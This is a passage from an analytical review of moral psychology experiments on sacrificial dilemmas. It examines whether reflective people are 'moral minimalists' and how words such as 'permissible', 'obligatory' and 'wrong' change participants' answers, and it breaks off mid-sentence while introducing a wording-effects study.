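Leniency alone, without nuance, could explain moral minimalism. Someone who is slow to condemn should be reluctant to call the sacrifice forbidden or required, since calling it required condemns anyone who doesn't carry it out. The two explanations make the same prediction about sacrificial dilemmas, so only other kinds of cases can distinguish them.

### Ten minor wrongs

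To measure leniency, Gouiran and Cova wrote short stories about small wrongs that seemed hard to justify. In one, Jennifer's dog fouls a park on a cold day. A sign tells owners to clean up, but Jennifer has no bag, doesn't want to walk back to the dispenser, and leaves. Participants rated how wrong this was from 1 ("not wrong at all") to 5 ("extremely wrong"). Before these stories, they rated a premeditated murder and the use of brown sugar instead of white in a cake, to fix the two ends of the scale.

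In the first study, 192 Americans rated 18 such stories. Gouiran and Cova kept ten, preferring those that people judged most harshly and disagreed about most, and reversed the ratings so that a higher score means more leniency. Scores averaged 3.09 and ranged from 1.20 to 4.40. More lenient people were less religious (r = −.40), less supportive of harsh treatment of criminals (r = −.33) and less likely to treat being moral as central to who they are (r = −.27). They were no more likely to be moral relativists (r = −.04).

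The stories probably leave some room for nuance. Jennifer is cold and has no bag, and a person who looks for considerations on both sides will find those. Gouiran and Cova later revised three of the ten stories, about a red light, a bar and jaywalking, because the acts in the original versions benefited somebody and had no bad consequences for others. A utilitarian would have had good reason to call those acts harmless, so part of the leniency score in the second study, which used the original versions, may reflect a concern with consequences.

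### Sacrifices and refusals of costly help

In the second study, 455 Americans rated the ten minor wrongs and then twelve more stories on the same scale. Three were classic sacrificial dilemmas. Three were similar, except that the victim was someone close to the person making the sacrifice, such as their child or friend. Three described odd but harmless acts, such as protected sex between siblings. In the last three, someone declined to make a large sacrifice to help others, for example by buying a house instead of giving the money to charity. The utilitarian answer is "not wrong" for the first nine of these twelve stories and "wrong" for the last three.

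Participants also took several tests of thinking style. Besides the CRT, they took a belief bias test, in which they judged whether arguments were valid, including valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid ones with true conclusions. Two questionnaires measured how much they enjoyed thinking hard and how far they trusted their intuitions.

Lenient people were more accepting of the classic sacrifices (r = .20), of sacrificing someone close (r = .19) and of odd but harmless acts (r = .38). They gave fewer utilitarian answers about refusals of help (r = −.21), because they didn't condemn the people who refused. They also tended to be slightly more reflective on most measures. Leniency correlated with scores on the CRT (r = .10), the belief bias test (r = .15) and trust in intuition (r = −.16), but not with enjoyment of hard thinking.

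None of the tests of thinking style predicted answers to the classic dilemmas (all correlations were between −.02 and .03). There was therefore no link for leniency to explain in the cases that produced the puzzle, so Gouiran and Cova could test their explanation only on the harmless acts and the refusals of help.

The link between leniency and accepting a sacrifice may also come partly from the method. Participants rated the minor wrongs and the sacrifices on the same five-point scale, so anyone who tends to pick low numbers will look lenient about both. The murder and brown sugar items should reduce this problem, but they fix only the ends of the scale. A different kind of question about the sacrifices would be a better check, and the third study included one.

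### Four questions about the same sacrifice

In the third study, 557 Americans completed the survey. Gouiran and Cova excluded two who didn't consent and 127 who failed an attention check, leaving 428. Each participant read 20 dilemmas and answered yes or no to these questions about every one.

- Is it appropriate to do this?
- Do you think this is the best option available?
- Do you think you have the moral duty to act that way?
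- Do you think this is morally permissible?

Gouiran and Cova added the last question halfway through, so only 192 people answered it. They treat judging a sacrifice "permissible" as the weakest degree of utilitarianism, judging it "best" as scalar utilitarianism, and judging it a "duty" as standard utilitarianism. They were "not exactly sure" how people would understand "appropriate", but kept it because earlier experimenters had used it.

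The dilemmas were ten pairs from *Not All Who Ponder Count Costs* (Byrd and Conway, 2019). In one dilemma of each pair, the harm prevents a greater harm. For example, a driver can avoid a mother and child only by hitting an old lady. In the other, the harm does no good overall. In the driver's case, the only way to avoid the mother and child is to hit a group of schoolchildren. The table shows how saying yes to the useful sacrifices correlated with leniency and with the tests of thinking style. This study replaced the questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking with one on actively open-minded thinking.

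| Question | CRT | Belief bias test | Open-minded thinking | Trust in intuition | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible? | .16 | .01 | −.05 | .11 | .08 |
| Appropriate? | .14 | −.05 | −.11 | .12 | .04 |
| Best option? | .12 | −.14 | −.13 | .13 | −.09 |
| Moral duty? | .08 | −.15 | −.16 | .14 | −.05 |

With 428 people, a correlation is significant if it is larger than about .10 in either direction. For "permissible", with 192 people, it has to be larger than about .14.

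If reflective people were minimalists, they would call the sacrifice permissible more often than others do, and call it a duty equally often or less. No test clearly shows both patterns. People with high CRT scores said "permissible" more often, but they didn't say "duty" less often. Among participants who had seen at most one of the CRT problems before, high scorers said "duty" significantly more often (r = .15). People who did well on the belief bias test or scored high on open-minded thinking said "duty" less often, but they didn't say "permissible" more often. People who trust their intuitions said yes slightly more often to every question, though on Greene's model we would expect them to reject the sacrifices.

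The order of the correlations fits the puzzle better than their size does. On the CRT, the belief bias test and the open-mindedness scale, the correlation falls at every step from "permissible" to "duty", and for trust in intuition it rises at every step. So as the question got stronger, reflective people favoured the sacrifice less, compared with other people. This is only a hint, because the steps are small and the figures for "permissible" come from only part of the sample.

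The same order suggests that people hear "appropriate" as something between "permissible" and "best". *Utilitarianism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Jaquet, Gouiran and Cova, 2022), which is based on the same survey, provides a further hint. Participants who said yes to the sacrifices tended to care less about animals, and on all three scales of attitudes to animals, the correlation for "appropriate" was closer to that for "best" than to that for "permissible". If people do hear the word this way, Greene's early question about whether it was "appropriate" to hit the switch was somewhat stronger than a question about permission.

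The most direct evidence would be the share of people who said yes to each question, which would show how many thought that a sacrifice was permissible, or even best, without being a duty. Neither paper gives these shares, although the data are public.

### Process dissociation

Gouiran and Cova also analysed the "appropriate" answers using process dissociation, a technique that Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, borrowed from memory research. Someone may accept a sacrifice because they want to save more lives or because killing doesn't much bother them, and we can't tell which from a single yes. Process dissociation tries to separate these motives by comparing answers to the useful sacrifices with answers to the pointless ones.

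In congruent dilemmas the harm is pointless, so concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both count against the act. In incongruent dilemmas the harm is a useful sacrifice, so the two concerns conflict. The model gives each person two probabilities: U, that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and D, that aversion to harm decides it when concern for outcomes doesn't. If neither decides it, the person accepts the harm.

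U is the probability that concern for overall welfare decides a person's answer, and D is the probability that aversion to harm decides it when concern for welfare does not. In a congruent dilemma, either concern leads the person to reject the harm, so the probability of rejection is U + (1 − U) × D. In an incongruent dilemma, only aversion to harm leads to rejection, so the probability is (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U then gives D.

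- U = share of "inappropriate" answers in congruent dilemmas − share of "inappropriate" answers in incongruent dilemmas
- D = share of "inappropriate" answers in incongruent dilemmas ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose someone answers "inappropriate" in 90% of the congruent dilemmas and 40% of the incongruent ones. Then U = .9 − .4 = .5, and D = .4 ÷ (1 − .5) = .8. A person who didn't mind harm at all would accept it in both kinds of dilemma and score 0 on U and D.

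Conway and Gawronski found that giving participants another mental task at the same time lowered U but left D unchanged, while encouraging empathy raised D but left U unchanged. The number of "appropriate" answers falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish these effects.

### Does U measure a belief about what is required?

If the question is whether a sacrifice is "appropriate", the formulas can't separate people who think it is required from people who think it is optional. The table shows the scores of people who reject every pointless harm and hold one consistent view about all ten useful sacrifices. The first and last groups would get the same scores on either reading of "appropriate".

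| View of the useful sacrifices | "Appropriate" understood as | Share "inappropriate", congruent | Share "inappropriate", incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| required | either | 100% | 0% | 1 | undefined |
| merely permissible | allowed | 100% | 0% | 1 | undefined |
| merely permissible | what one should do | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| forbidden | either | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A minimalist gets either the perfect utilitarian score or the perfect deontological score, depending on how they understand "appropriate", so process dissociation is still affected by the word's ambiguity. It usefully removes people who are indifferent to harm from the utilitarian group, but it leaves minimalists there.

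*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) provides evidence that U isn't a belief about duty. Students were given one of two sets of dilemmas. U averaged .55 when the victim's death was a side effect of saving the others and .28 when it was the means of saving them. Someone who believes that one must always produce the best outcome should treat the two sets alike. Ludwig and colleagues had expected U to be the same in both. They also warn that experimenters can't treat different questions as equivalent. They asked whether participants would do the act, not whether it was appropriate.

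Gouiran and Cova could also have calculated U from the "duty" answers, because they asked about duty in all 20 dilemmas. Suppose the person in the worked example denies having a duty in all the congruent dilemmas and in nine of the ten incongruent ones. U would then be 1 − .9 = .1 instead of .5, a much better description of someone who accepts many sacrifices but thinks few of them are required. But the formula for D would no longer make sense, because saying that an act isn't a duty doesn't express aversion to it.

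Another problem with U is that one of its two terms is the rate at which people reject pointless harms. Suppose two people each call half of the useful sacrifices inappropriate. One rejects all ten pointless harms and scores 1 − .5 = .5, and the other rejects seven and scores .7 − .5 = .2, although they reject the useful sacrifices equally often. Jaquet and colleagues make this objection themselves, describing U as "a blend of sensitiveness to harm and utilitarian decision-making".

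Participants in Jaquet and colleagues' survey called 33% of the pointless harms appropriate, whereas Ludwig and colleagues' participants accepted only 14% in their first experiment and 21% in their second. Jaquet and colleagues suspect that the pointless harms weren't as obviously wrong as they had intended. Careless answers may also explain the higher rate, since almost a quarter of the people who completed the survey had already failed an attention check.

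The next table splits U into its two parts. The last column gives the correlation with U after Gouiran and Cova excluded the 159 people who accepted more than three of the ten pointless harms.

| Measure | Accepting useful sacrifices | Accepting pointless harms | U | U after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | .14 | .12 | .00 | .12 |
| Belief bias test | −.05 | −.34 | .35 | .24 |
| Open-minded thinking | −.11 | −.36 | .30 | .17 |
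| Trust in intuition | .12 | .20 | −.10 | −.02 |
| Leniency | .04 | −.25 | .26 | .15 |

People who did well on the belief bias test had much higher U scores because they were better at rejecting pointless sacrifices, not because they were more willing to accept useful ones. The same is true of open-minded thinkers. The exclusions reduce this effect but can't remove it, because the remaining participants could still differ by up to three in the number of pointless harms they accepted. High CRT scorers, however, were a little more willing to accept both kinds of harm, so their U scores were no higher than anyone else's.

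These results agree only partly with those of Byrd and Conway, who found that arithmetic reflection, measured by the CRT, predicted only U, while logical reflection, measured by syllogisms, predicted both U and D. Gouiran and Cova also found that the belief bias test predicted both, but its correlation with D fell from r = .25 to .01 after the exclusions. The CRT's correlation with U appeared only after the exclusions and was just short of significance.

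The problem may extend to the strongest evidence for the dual-process model. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, first tested more than 1,200 people on ordinary sacrificial dilemmas and found inconclusive evidence of a link between reasoning and accepting the sacrifice. When they used process dissociation, reasoning was clearly linked to utilitarian judgment. They conclude that differences in aversion to harm had obscured this link in the older method. That may be right, but good reasoners could also score higher on U because they read carefully and notice when a harm is pointless. Separate correlations for the two kinds of dilemma, like those in the table, would show which explanation is better.

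### How much leniency explains

Gouiran and Cova tested their explanation with a mediation analysis, which splits the link between thinking style and U into a part that runs through leniency (the indirect effect) and a part that doesn't (the direct effect). The indirect effect is the link between thinking style and leniency multiplied by the link between leniency and U among people with the same thinking style. It was .066 and the direct effect was .401, so leniency accounts for about 14% of the total. In the second study, leniency accounted for 15% of the link between thinking style and judgments about harmless acts, and 16% of the link with judgments about refusals of help. The indirect effects are statistically significant, but most of each link has some other source.

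Gouiran and Cova understandably left the CRT out of the analysis in the third study because it predicted neither U nor leniency. But Royzman and colleagues had found the puzzle with the CRT, and it was the only test in the third study whose high scorers were significantly more likely to call the sacrifices permissible. Leniency can't explain this result, since it was unrelated to CRT scores in that study (r = .01).

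The indirect effect may not describe the process Gouiran and Cova proposed, in which lenient people look utilitarian because they are slow to call a sacrifice wrong. In the third study, lenient people were hardly more likely than others to call the sacrifices appropriate (r = .04) or permissible (r = .08). Their U scores were higher mainly because they rejected more of the pointless harms. Gouiran and Cova take this to show that leniency isn't moral indifference, which is fair, but a tendency to condemn less can't explain why lenient people rejected more of these harms.

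The link between trusting intuitions, judging harshly and having a low U score may arise because some people tend to say yes and choose high numbers whatever the question is. They would call more of the pointless harms appropriate, which would lower their U scores. They would also rate minor wrongs as more serious and agree that they trust their intuitions. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would also account for the fact that people who trust their intuitions said yes more often to all four questions about the sacrifices.

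Even a larger indirect effect wouldn't show that reflection makes people lenient, or that leniency changes their judgments of sacrifices, because Gouiran and Cova measured all of these at one time. They did vary whether participants solved the reasoning problems before or after the stories, in case solving them put people in a more reflective mood, but the order made no difference. They acknowledge that a third factor could influence both reflection and leniency. Religion and politics are good candidates. Religious people in the first study were much less lenient, and other researchers have found that reflective people tend to be less religious.

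Experimental evidence suggests that reflection doesn't make people more lenient. In the study by Ng and colleagues that Kara-Yakoubian describes, reflection increased people's sensitivity to moral norms and didn't change their general preference for acting or not acting. If reflection made people lenient, we would expect them to take norms against harm less seriously. These results may differ from those based on the CRT and similar tests because Ng and colleagues prompted people to reflect on the spot, while the tests measure a lasting tendency.

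*Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024), a doctoral thesis that also uses process dissociation, links reflection to utilitarian judgments about sacrificing oneself as well as others. This is compatible with the finding that reflective people don't condemn those who refuse costly help. Someone can approve of giving up one's life for five strangers whether they see it as optional or required, and if they see it as optional, they need not blame a person who declines.

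Apparently nobody has repeated the four-question design, but the existing data could test the role of leniency better than the mediation analysis did. For each useful sacrifice, the 192 people who answered all four questions either denied that it was permissible, called it permissible but not a duty, or called it a duty. If leniency produces minimalism, people with higher leniency scores should give the middle answer more often and each of the others less often. Repeating this comparison with CRT and belief bias scores would show whether reflective people share this pattern.

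## Asking what is obligatory and asking what is impermissible

A person could consistently answer yes to Gouiran and Cova's question about whether an act is "permissible" and no to their question about whether it is a "duty". But when somebody has only two options, one is obligatory exactly when the other is impermissible, so people should give matching answers to those two questions. If they don't, their answers depend partly on which question they were asked, and the same might be true of the 36% of Sheskin and Baumard's participants who said that John is required to throw the switch.

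Koralus and Alfano (2016), in *Reasons-based moral judgment and the erotetic theory*, report that people's answers about what is obligatory often do not match their answers about what is impermissible. They attribute this to the question asked, which affects the reasons people use.

### How a question selects reasons

"Erotetic" means concerned with questions, and the theory began as an account of ordinary reasoning. Suppose a hand of cards contains either an ace and a queen or else a king, and you learn that it contains an ace. About 90% of people conclude that it must contain a queen. That doesn't follow, because the hand could contain an ace and a king. According to the theory, people turn the first statement into a question with two possible answers, and take the ace to show that the answer is "an ace and a queen".

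Koralus and Alfano think that moral judgment works in a similar way:

1. The question sets out the possible answers.
2. People look for reasons that directly support one of them.
3. They choose the answer with the best direct support. A reason that bears on the question only through a further inference tends to drop out, even if they understand it and care about it.

In their main example, Jane and some neighbours are hiding in a cellar from soldiers who have orders to kill every civilian. Jane's baby starts to cry, and she covers his mouth, which also stops him breathing. She can keep her hand there or remove it.

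Suppose we ask which act is *obligatory*. Saving the neighbours is a strong reason to say that Jane must keep her hand over her baby's mouth. Respect for the baby's body is a weaker reason to say that she must remove it, so these two reasons favour keeping it there. That she would be smothering her own child is a reason to call keeping her hand there impermissible. To use that reason to answer a question about obligation, a person has to infer that if keeping her hand there is impermissible, Jane must remove it, because that is her only other option.

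If we ask instead which act is *impermissible*, the smothering is directly relevant and saving the neighbours only indirectly so. The same person, with the same values, could therefore call keeping the hand there obligatory when asked what is obligatory, and impermissible when asked what is impermissible.

Rival theories don't predict this difference. On one view, people give each outcome a value and favour the best. On another, Greene's model, the thought of smothering a baby sets off an emotional alarm. Either way, the answers to the two questions should match, because the values and the alarm are the same whichever question we ask.

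### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 812 people on Mechanical Turk read Jane's story and had to select either the morally obligatory act or the morally impermissible one. Koralus and Alfano listed reasons for and against each act. The reasons were strong for and against keeping the hand in place, and weaker for and against removing it. Koralus and Alfano excluded a few dozen people who selected both acts or neither, or wrote that Jane had other options.

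Of the people asked which action was obligatory, 73.8% chose keeping the hand in place. If the answers had matched, about the same share of the people asked which was impermissible would have chosen removing it, but only 53.2% did. The other 46.8% chose keeping it there.

The second experiment, with 770 people after exclusions, moved the emotional language, such as "murder" and "war crime", to the option of removing the hand. 70% called keeping it there obligatory and 57.2% called removing it impermissible. Koralus and Alfano say the effect stayed "virtually the same" and conclude that emotional wording doesn't cause it, but the gap fell from 20.6 points to 12.8. A fall of that size could easily be due to chance, but samples this small can't show that emotional wording makes no difference.

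The third experiment used six dilemmas, only one of which, Jane's, was about killing. It had 1,541 participants, 1,329 after exclusions, and each answered the same question about all six dilemmas. Half of them saw lists of reasons. Without the lists, the answers to the two questions nearly matched, with gaps of 1.2 to 7.9 points, none of them significant. With the lists, four of the six gaps were significant. Koralus and Alfano conclude that people's answers to the two questions differ when the question interacts with a set of reasons.

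However, they report only the size of each gap, and its direction matters because the theory predicts that an option with strong reasons on both sides will attract more than its share of answers to both questions. For the option in each dilemma that fits this description, judging by the lists, the next table adds the share of participants who called it obligatory to the share who called it impermissible. If people respect the link between the two words, the total is 100%. If the theory is right, the total is higher when participants see the lists.

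| Option with strong reasons for and against | Obligatory | Impermissible | Total | Total without lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane keeps her hand on the baby's mouth | 61.7% | 47.6% | 109.3% | 107.9% |
| A mother pulls her noisy child from a library table, hurting her fingers | 70.2% | 43.7% | 113.9% | 101.7% |
| A governor refuses to pardon a woman with an excessive sentence | 24.6% | 56.3% | 80.9% | 103.5% |
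| A student lets a friend copy in an exam | 14.9% | 62.8% | 77.7% | 98.8% |
| A wife sleeps with an official to get her husband a kidney | 32.5% | 60.8% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| A player rejects an insulting share of some money | 49.4% | 51.5% | 100.9% | 102.5% |

Only the first two totals are clearly above 100%. The two largest gaps, for the pardon and the exam, are in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. In Jane's case, the lists made almost no difference. Part of her gap may come from an instruction, included only in the "impermissible" version, to imagine that she had just two courses of action.

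### Neglected reasons or a confusing question

*Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) defends another explanation of such gaps, partly based on work by Chen and Proctor. Negative questions are harder, so people answer them more carelessly, and careless answers pull every percentage towards 50. Suppose 70% of people favour one of two options, and carelessness lowers this to 60% when the question is negative. Then 70% choose the popular option and 40% reject it, a total of 110%, while the total for the other option is 90%. On this account, the total depends on which option is more popular, not on which has strong reasons both for and against it.

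That fits the table well. Totals are above 100% for the popular options (keeping the hand in place and pulling the child away) and below 100% for the unpopular ones (refusing the pardon, cheating and sleeping with the official). Ganzach calls for an experiment in which the option with strong reasons on both sides is the less attractive one, because the two explanations then make opposite predictions. Koralus and Alfano had already run something close to this with the pardon and the exam, and their results favour the noise explanation.

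The lists seem to have caused the confusion. They changed the "obligatory" answers fairly little, but in all six dilemmas they moved the "impermissible" answers about halfway to 50%, or further. Without a list, 74.8% of participants called it impermissible to refuse the pardon. When the list under that option included "Destroying a young woman's life", the figure was 56.3%, although the theory predicts that such a reason would raise it. The layout may be the cause. Under the statement that it is impermissible for the student to sit next to her friend, the first reasons were "Demonstrating loyalty" and "Helping her friend without judging him". Some participants may have lost track of what they were selecting, or read "impermissible" as "permissible".

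Some independent evidence suggests that questions about what is ruled out take more work to answer. *Naïve deontics* (Bucciarelli, 2005) found that people can list both the permissible and the impermissible states of affairs that follow from a rule. But *Deontics* (Bucciarelli, 2019) reports experiments suggesting that people reasoning about rules picture what is permissible rather than what is impermissible, which leads them into predictable mistakes.

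A similar dispute surrounds the experiment that Koralus and Alfano adapted. In 1993, Eldar Shafir asked people to settle a custody case between a parent who was average in every way and a parent with marked strengths and weaknesses. Of those asked to award custody, 64% chose the second parent, as did 55% of those asked to deny it, a total of 119%. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two gave the original result, two gave the opposite, and four, including the custody case, showed no effect. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that some of the descriptions had changed their meaning, such as "average working hours", which had once seemed neutral and now seemed attractive. With updated descriptions, the second parent's totals were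 128% and 119%.

In the first of these new versions, 71% awarded custody to the second parent and 57% denied that parent custody. Noise alone can't easily explain two majorities, because it pulls answers towards 50% but not past it. So Shafir and Cheek have good evidence that people sometimes use different reasons for the two questions. In Koralus and Alfano's experiments, however, no option was judged obligatory by one clear majority and impermissible by another. The 50% line helps distinguish the two explanations, although Koralus and Alfano call it "arbitrary".

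The question format also creates a problem for moral minimalists, who think that both acts are permissible. The instruction was to select what it is obligatory, or impermissible, for Jane to do, and they believe that nothing is. They might select keeping the hand in place as the act with most to be said for it or, in the other group, as the act with most to be said against it. This would produce the gap without any failure of logic, because neither answer would state what they believe. Only six people in the first experiment refused to call either act impermissible. This shows that few people will defy an instruction to choose, not that minimalists are rare. An option such as "neither act is obligatory" would have identified them.

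### From facts to "must", "should" and "may"

A trolley story describes tracks, workmen and a switch, and says nothing about what anyone ought to do. Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, ask how people get from such a description to a moral verdict. They propose a general habit that they call deontic introduction, and break it into steps. For the driver of a runaway trolley, the steps are:

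1. Saving the five would be good.
2. Turning the trolley would cause them to survive.
3. So turning the trolley is good.
4. So turning it is permissible, or even something the driver ought to do.

The habit extends beyond morality. People infer that Sue should take malaria pills when they are told that the pills will make her less likely to catch malaria. They withdraw that conclusion if they learn that the pills are only sugar, because the second step has failed.

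To test whether utilitarian judgments depend on this habit, Elqayam and colleagues wrote three dilemmas and ran two online experiments, with 95 and 188 participants after exclusions. In one dilemma, an anthropologist called Ben is studying a sect whose religion restricts fruit and vegetables, and many members have scurvy. Getting them to eat more of these foods will save them from it but conflicts with their beliefs. Participants rated how strongly it followed that Ben *must*, *must not*, *should*, *should not*, *may* or *need not* get them to eat more, from 1 ("definitely does not follow") to 7 ("definitely follows"). They rated the same six verbs for respecting the members' beliefs, and separately rated how morally right each act was. Because participants gave ratings rather than yes or no answers, the experiments don't show how many people accepted "may" but rejected "must".

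Some participants also read a passage that undermined the inference or highlighted the rule against it.

| Added information | Conclusions about changing the diet | Conclusions about respecting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The members have a life-threatening allergy to fruit and vegetables | changed for every verb except "may" | no clear change |
| Another food in their diet stops them absorbing vitamin C | changed for "must", "must not", "should not" and "need not" | changed only for "should" |
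| They could eat beef liver instead, which their religion allows | borderline changes for "must" and "should not" | no change |
| A professional code tells Ben to respect their beliefs | weaker in both experiments, for most verbs | no change in the first experiment; mostly stronger in the second |

Ratings of rightness followed much the same pattern. Getting the members to change their diet seemed less right when it would harm them or wouldn't cure them, while respecting their beliefs seemed about as right as before. Elqayam and colleagues conclude that utilitarian judgment belongs to the same family as deontic introduction, because it creates a new "ought" from facts about consequences, whereas deontological judgment applies rules that people already hold.

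The experiments support a weaker claim. All three sets of facts that undermined the inference were about food, so they naturally affected conclusions about food. A matching test would undermine the rule, for example by telling participants that the members had given up their religious restrictions, and measure whether "Ben must respect their beliefs" lost support. People also don't have to be utilitarians to withdraw "Ben should change their diet" on learning that the diet would kill them. Deontic introduction explains why people treat a good result as a reason to act, but not why they would conclude that they must produce the *best* result. That conclusion requires comparing all the options and then inferring "required" from "best".

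In their fourth step, Elqayam and colleagues overlook the difference between "permissible" and "ought", and they make a related slip in interpreting their results. They write that if it is permissible for Ben to change the members' diet, it is impermissible for him to respect their beliefs. That would follow if changing the diet were *required*. If it is only permissible, respecting their beliefs may be permissible too. He might also do both by persuading them gently, so it isn't surprising that ratings of one act could change while ratings of the other did not.

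Participants did answer logically about a single act, in that support for "need not" rose when support for "must" fell. The exception was "may", for which support hardly changed even when the food would be deadly. Elqayam and colleagues warn that experiments which ask only about permissibility could miss real effects. The warning is reasonable, but some participants may have read "Ben may get the sect members to eat more" as a prediction that he might succeed.

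### How far the question could explain the 36%

Koralus and Alfano's theory implies that more people would answer yes if asked whether John is *required* to throw the switch. The five lives are a direct reason to say yes. The workman's death is a reason to call throwing the switch forbidden, which bears on the question only indirectly, so some people would overlook it. In Jane's case, too, more people favoured the sacrifice when the question was about what is obligatory. If the theory is right, fewer than 36% would have said that John is forbidden to leave the trolley alone.

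Other features of the question could have lowered the figure. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* examines why more people say in surveys that something should not be allowed than say it should be forbidden. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported the explanation that people with no firm view say no whether they are asked if something should be allowed or if it should be forbidden. Such a person would also say no if asked whether John is required to throw the switch, and Sheskin and Baumard would count that answer as a denial of the utilitarian verdict.

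Participants with a view would be evenly split on whether John must act only if 28% of all participants were undecided. The undecided would presumably also say no to "acceptable". Only 30% of participants said no to it, so almost nobody would be left who thought that throwing the switch was forbidden. That is hard to believe, because Lanteri's law students and most later samples include a substantial group who reject the sacrifice.

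The answers participants can choose from matter more. When Koralus and Alfano's participants had to select which of two acts was obligatory, between 62% and 74% chose smothering a baby, a much more disturbing act than throwing a switch. Sheskin and Baumard's participants could say that an act was not obligatory. Their format is better for measuring how many people think an act is required, because it doesn't assume that one of the acts is.

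Someone who accepts the 36% figure can also point out that Sheskin and Baumard's story came with no list of reasons. When Koralus and Alfano left out their lists, answers to the two questions differed by only about 3.5 points on average. Correcting for careless answers doesn't support the sceptic either, since it lowers the 36%.

When the other track was empty, 92% said yes to the same question in the same format. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* (2006) concludes that "forbid" and "allow" questions measure attitudes equally well, but that people with similar attitudes answer differently depending on which word is used. If the same is true of "required", the word partly determines the exact percentage but doesn't account for the fall from 92% to 36%.

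## Permitted but wrong: how the moral word changes the answer

In deontic logic, if it is acceptable for John to throw the switch, then it is not wrong. Psychologists rely on this equivalence whenever they compare experiments that asked whether a sacrifice is "acceptable", "permissible", "appropriate" or "not wrong". Ordinary speakers may not use the words this way. It seems wrong to waste good food, but it would be odd to tell someone they aren't permitted to waste food they paid for. If people think about the trolley similarly, the 70% or so who call turning it acceptable may include some who think turning it is wrong.

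### Choices within a person's rights

In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya looked for acts that people judge both wrong and permissible. Philosophers call such acts suberogatory, the counterpart of supererogatory acts, which are admirable but not required.

The first experiment used four stories adapted from the philosopher Julia Driver, each with a kind and an unkind ending. A plane passenger gives up a seat so that two newlyweds can sit together, or keeps it. Jamie, the only known compatible donor, offers a kidney to a cousin with severe kidney failure, or doesn't. Sam puts off mowing the lawn early on a Sunday because the neighbours are asleep, or mows it anyway. Alex gives a raffle prize to hurricane relief, or claims a holiday she doesn't much want. Participants rated how permissible, good and obligatory each choice was, using sliders from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral.

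A second version (1b) replaced "good or bad" with "right or wrong", because many things are bad without being morally wrong. Later experiments kept the newlyweds and added two stories in which refusing to help could lead to deaths. In one, based on Thomson's 1971 thought experiment about abortion, Alex wakes up in hospital and learns that a doctor has connected her to an injured stranger, who will probably die unless she stays connected for a month. In the other, Jones owns a well and refuses to share water with a town that will run out within days.

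The table shows how far from neutral the unkind choices were on average, as Murray and colleagues report. They give no averages for experiment 4, which had 256 participants and showed the same overall pattern.

| Experiment | Participants | Points towards "bad" or "wrong" | Points towards "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 311 | 17 (bad) | 9 |
| 1b | 318 | 8 (wrong) | 13 |
| 2 | 316 | 16 (bad) | 14 |
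| 3 | 237 | 8 (wrong) | 23 |

People condemned the unkind choices mildly and still leaned towards calling them permissible. In experiment 1a, Murray and colleagues measured distances from the average of all the ratings, 53.5, and not from 50. If they did the same in 1b and the average was similar, even the choices people judged "wrong" scored about 45 out of 100 for rightness, which is close to neutral.

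The averages also don't show that any one person held both views. Suppose half the participants rate an unkind choice 90 for permissibility and 50 for rightness, and the other half rate it 36 and 40. The averages are 63 and 45, which makes the choice look permissible but wrong, though no participant rated it that way. Each participant rated each choice on every scale, so Murray and colleagues could have counted the people who rated a choice both permissible and wrong. Their interpretation is plausible, but that count would be better evidence for it.

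Experiments 3 and 4 also investigated the reasons behind the two judgments. In experiment 3, participants rated how far the person had a right to act that way. In experiment 4, they rated whether a good or a bad person would do such a thing.

| Predictor | Effect on permissibility | Effect on rightness |
|---|---|---|
| having the right to do it | 4.21 (2.75 to 5.68) | −0.22 (−1.44 to 1.01) |
| what a good person would do | 1.48 (−0.94 to 3.90) | 7.50 (5.47 to 9.52) |

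The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. The slopes are presumably in points per standard deviation of the predictor, since a slope of 4 for each point on a 100-point slider would exceed the scale. If so, people who were one standard deviation more convinced that Jones had a right to refuse rated his refusal about four points more permissible but no more right.

Murray and colleagues conclude that "permissible" tracks what a person is entitled to do, while "wrong" tracks the character that the act reveals. If you refuse to change seats, the newlyweds may think you selfish, but they can't demand that you move. The link between rights and permissibility is less surprising, because "he has the right to do it" and "he is permitted to do it" mean nearly the same thing. A correlation between them is better evidence of how people understand the word "permissible" than of why they make the judgment.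 No participant rated both rights and character, and Murray and colleagues didn't vary either one experimentally. The interval for character's effect on permissibility reaches 3.90, so a smaller link between those two may also exist.

"Permissible" also seems to imply some approval, beyond "within their rights". In experiments 1a, 1b and 2, participants rated the kind choices roughly 16 to 20 points more permissible than the unkind ones, although everyone is as free to keep a seat as to give it up. In experiment 3, however, the gap was under 4 points and not significant.

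### The same words in sacrificial dilemmas

Murray and colleagues also tested sacrificial dilemmas and found no comparable gap between "bad" and "permissible". They explain that a dilemma sets one strict norm against another, so participants call the option that follows their favoured norm good and permissible, and the other wrong and impermissible. This explanation fits the two strict patterns but not moral minimalism, which at least 63% of Lanteri's students showed in the switch case. A minimalist considers both of the bystander's options permissible but may still judge one worse, as in the story of the newlyweds.

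O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested directly whether the choice of word matters. Their final sample was 740 Americans, who each read 15 stories about trolleys, incest, lying, drunk driving and other matters. After each one, participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9. Each person saw one of four adjectives throughout, and for half of them "morally" came before it. Averaged over all the stories, the ratings were:

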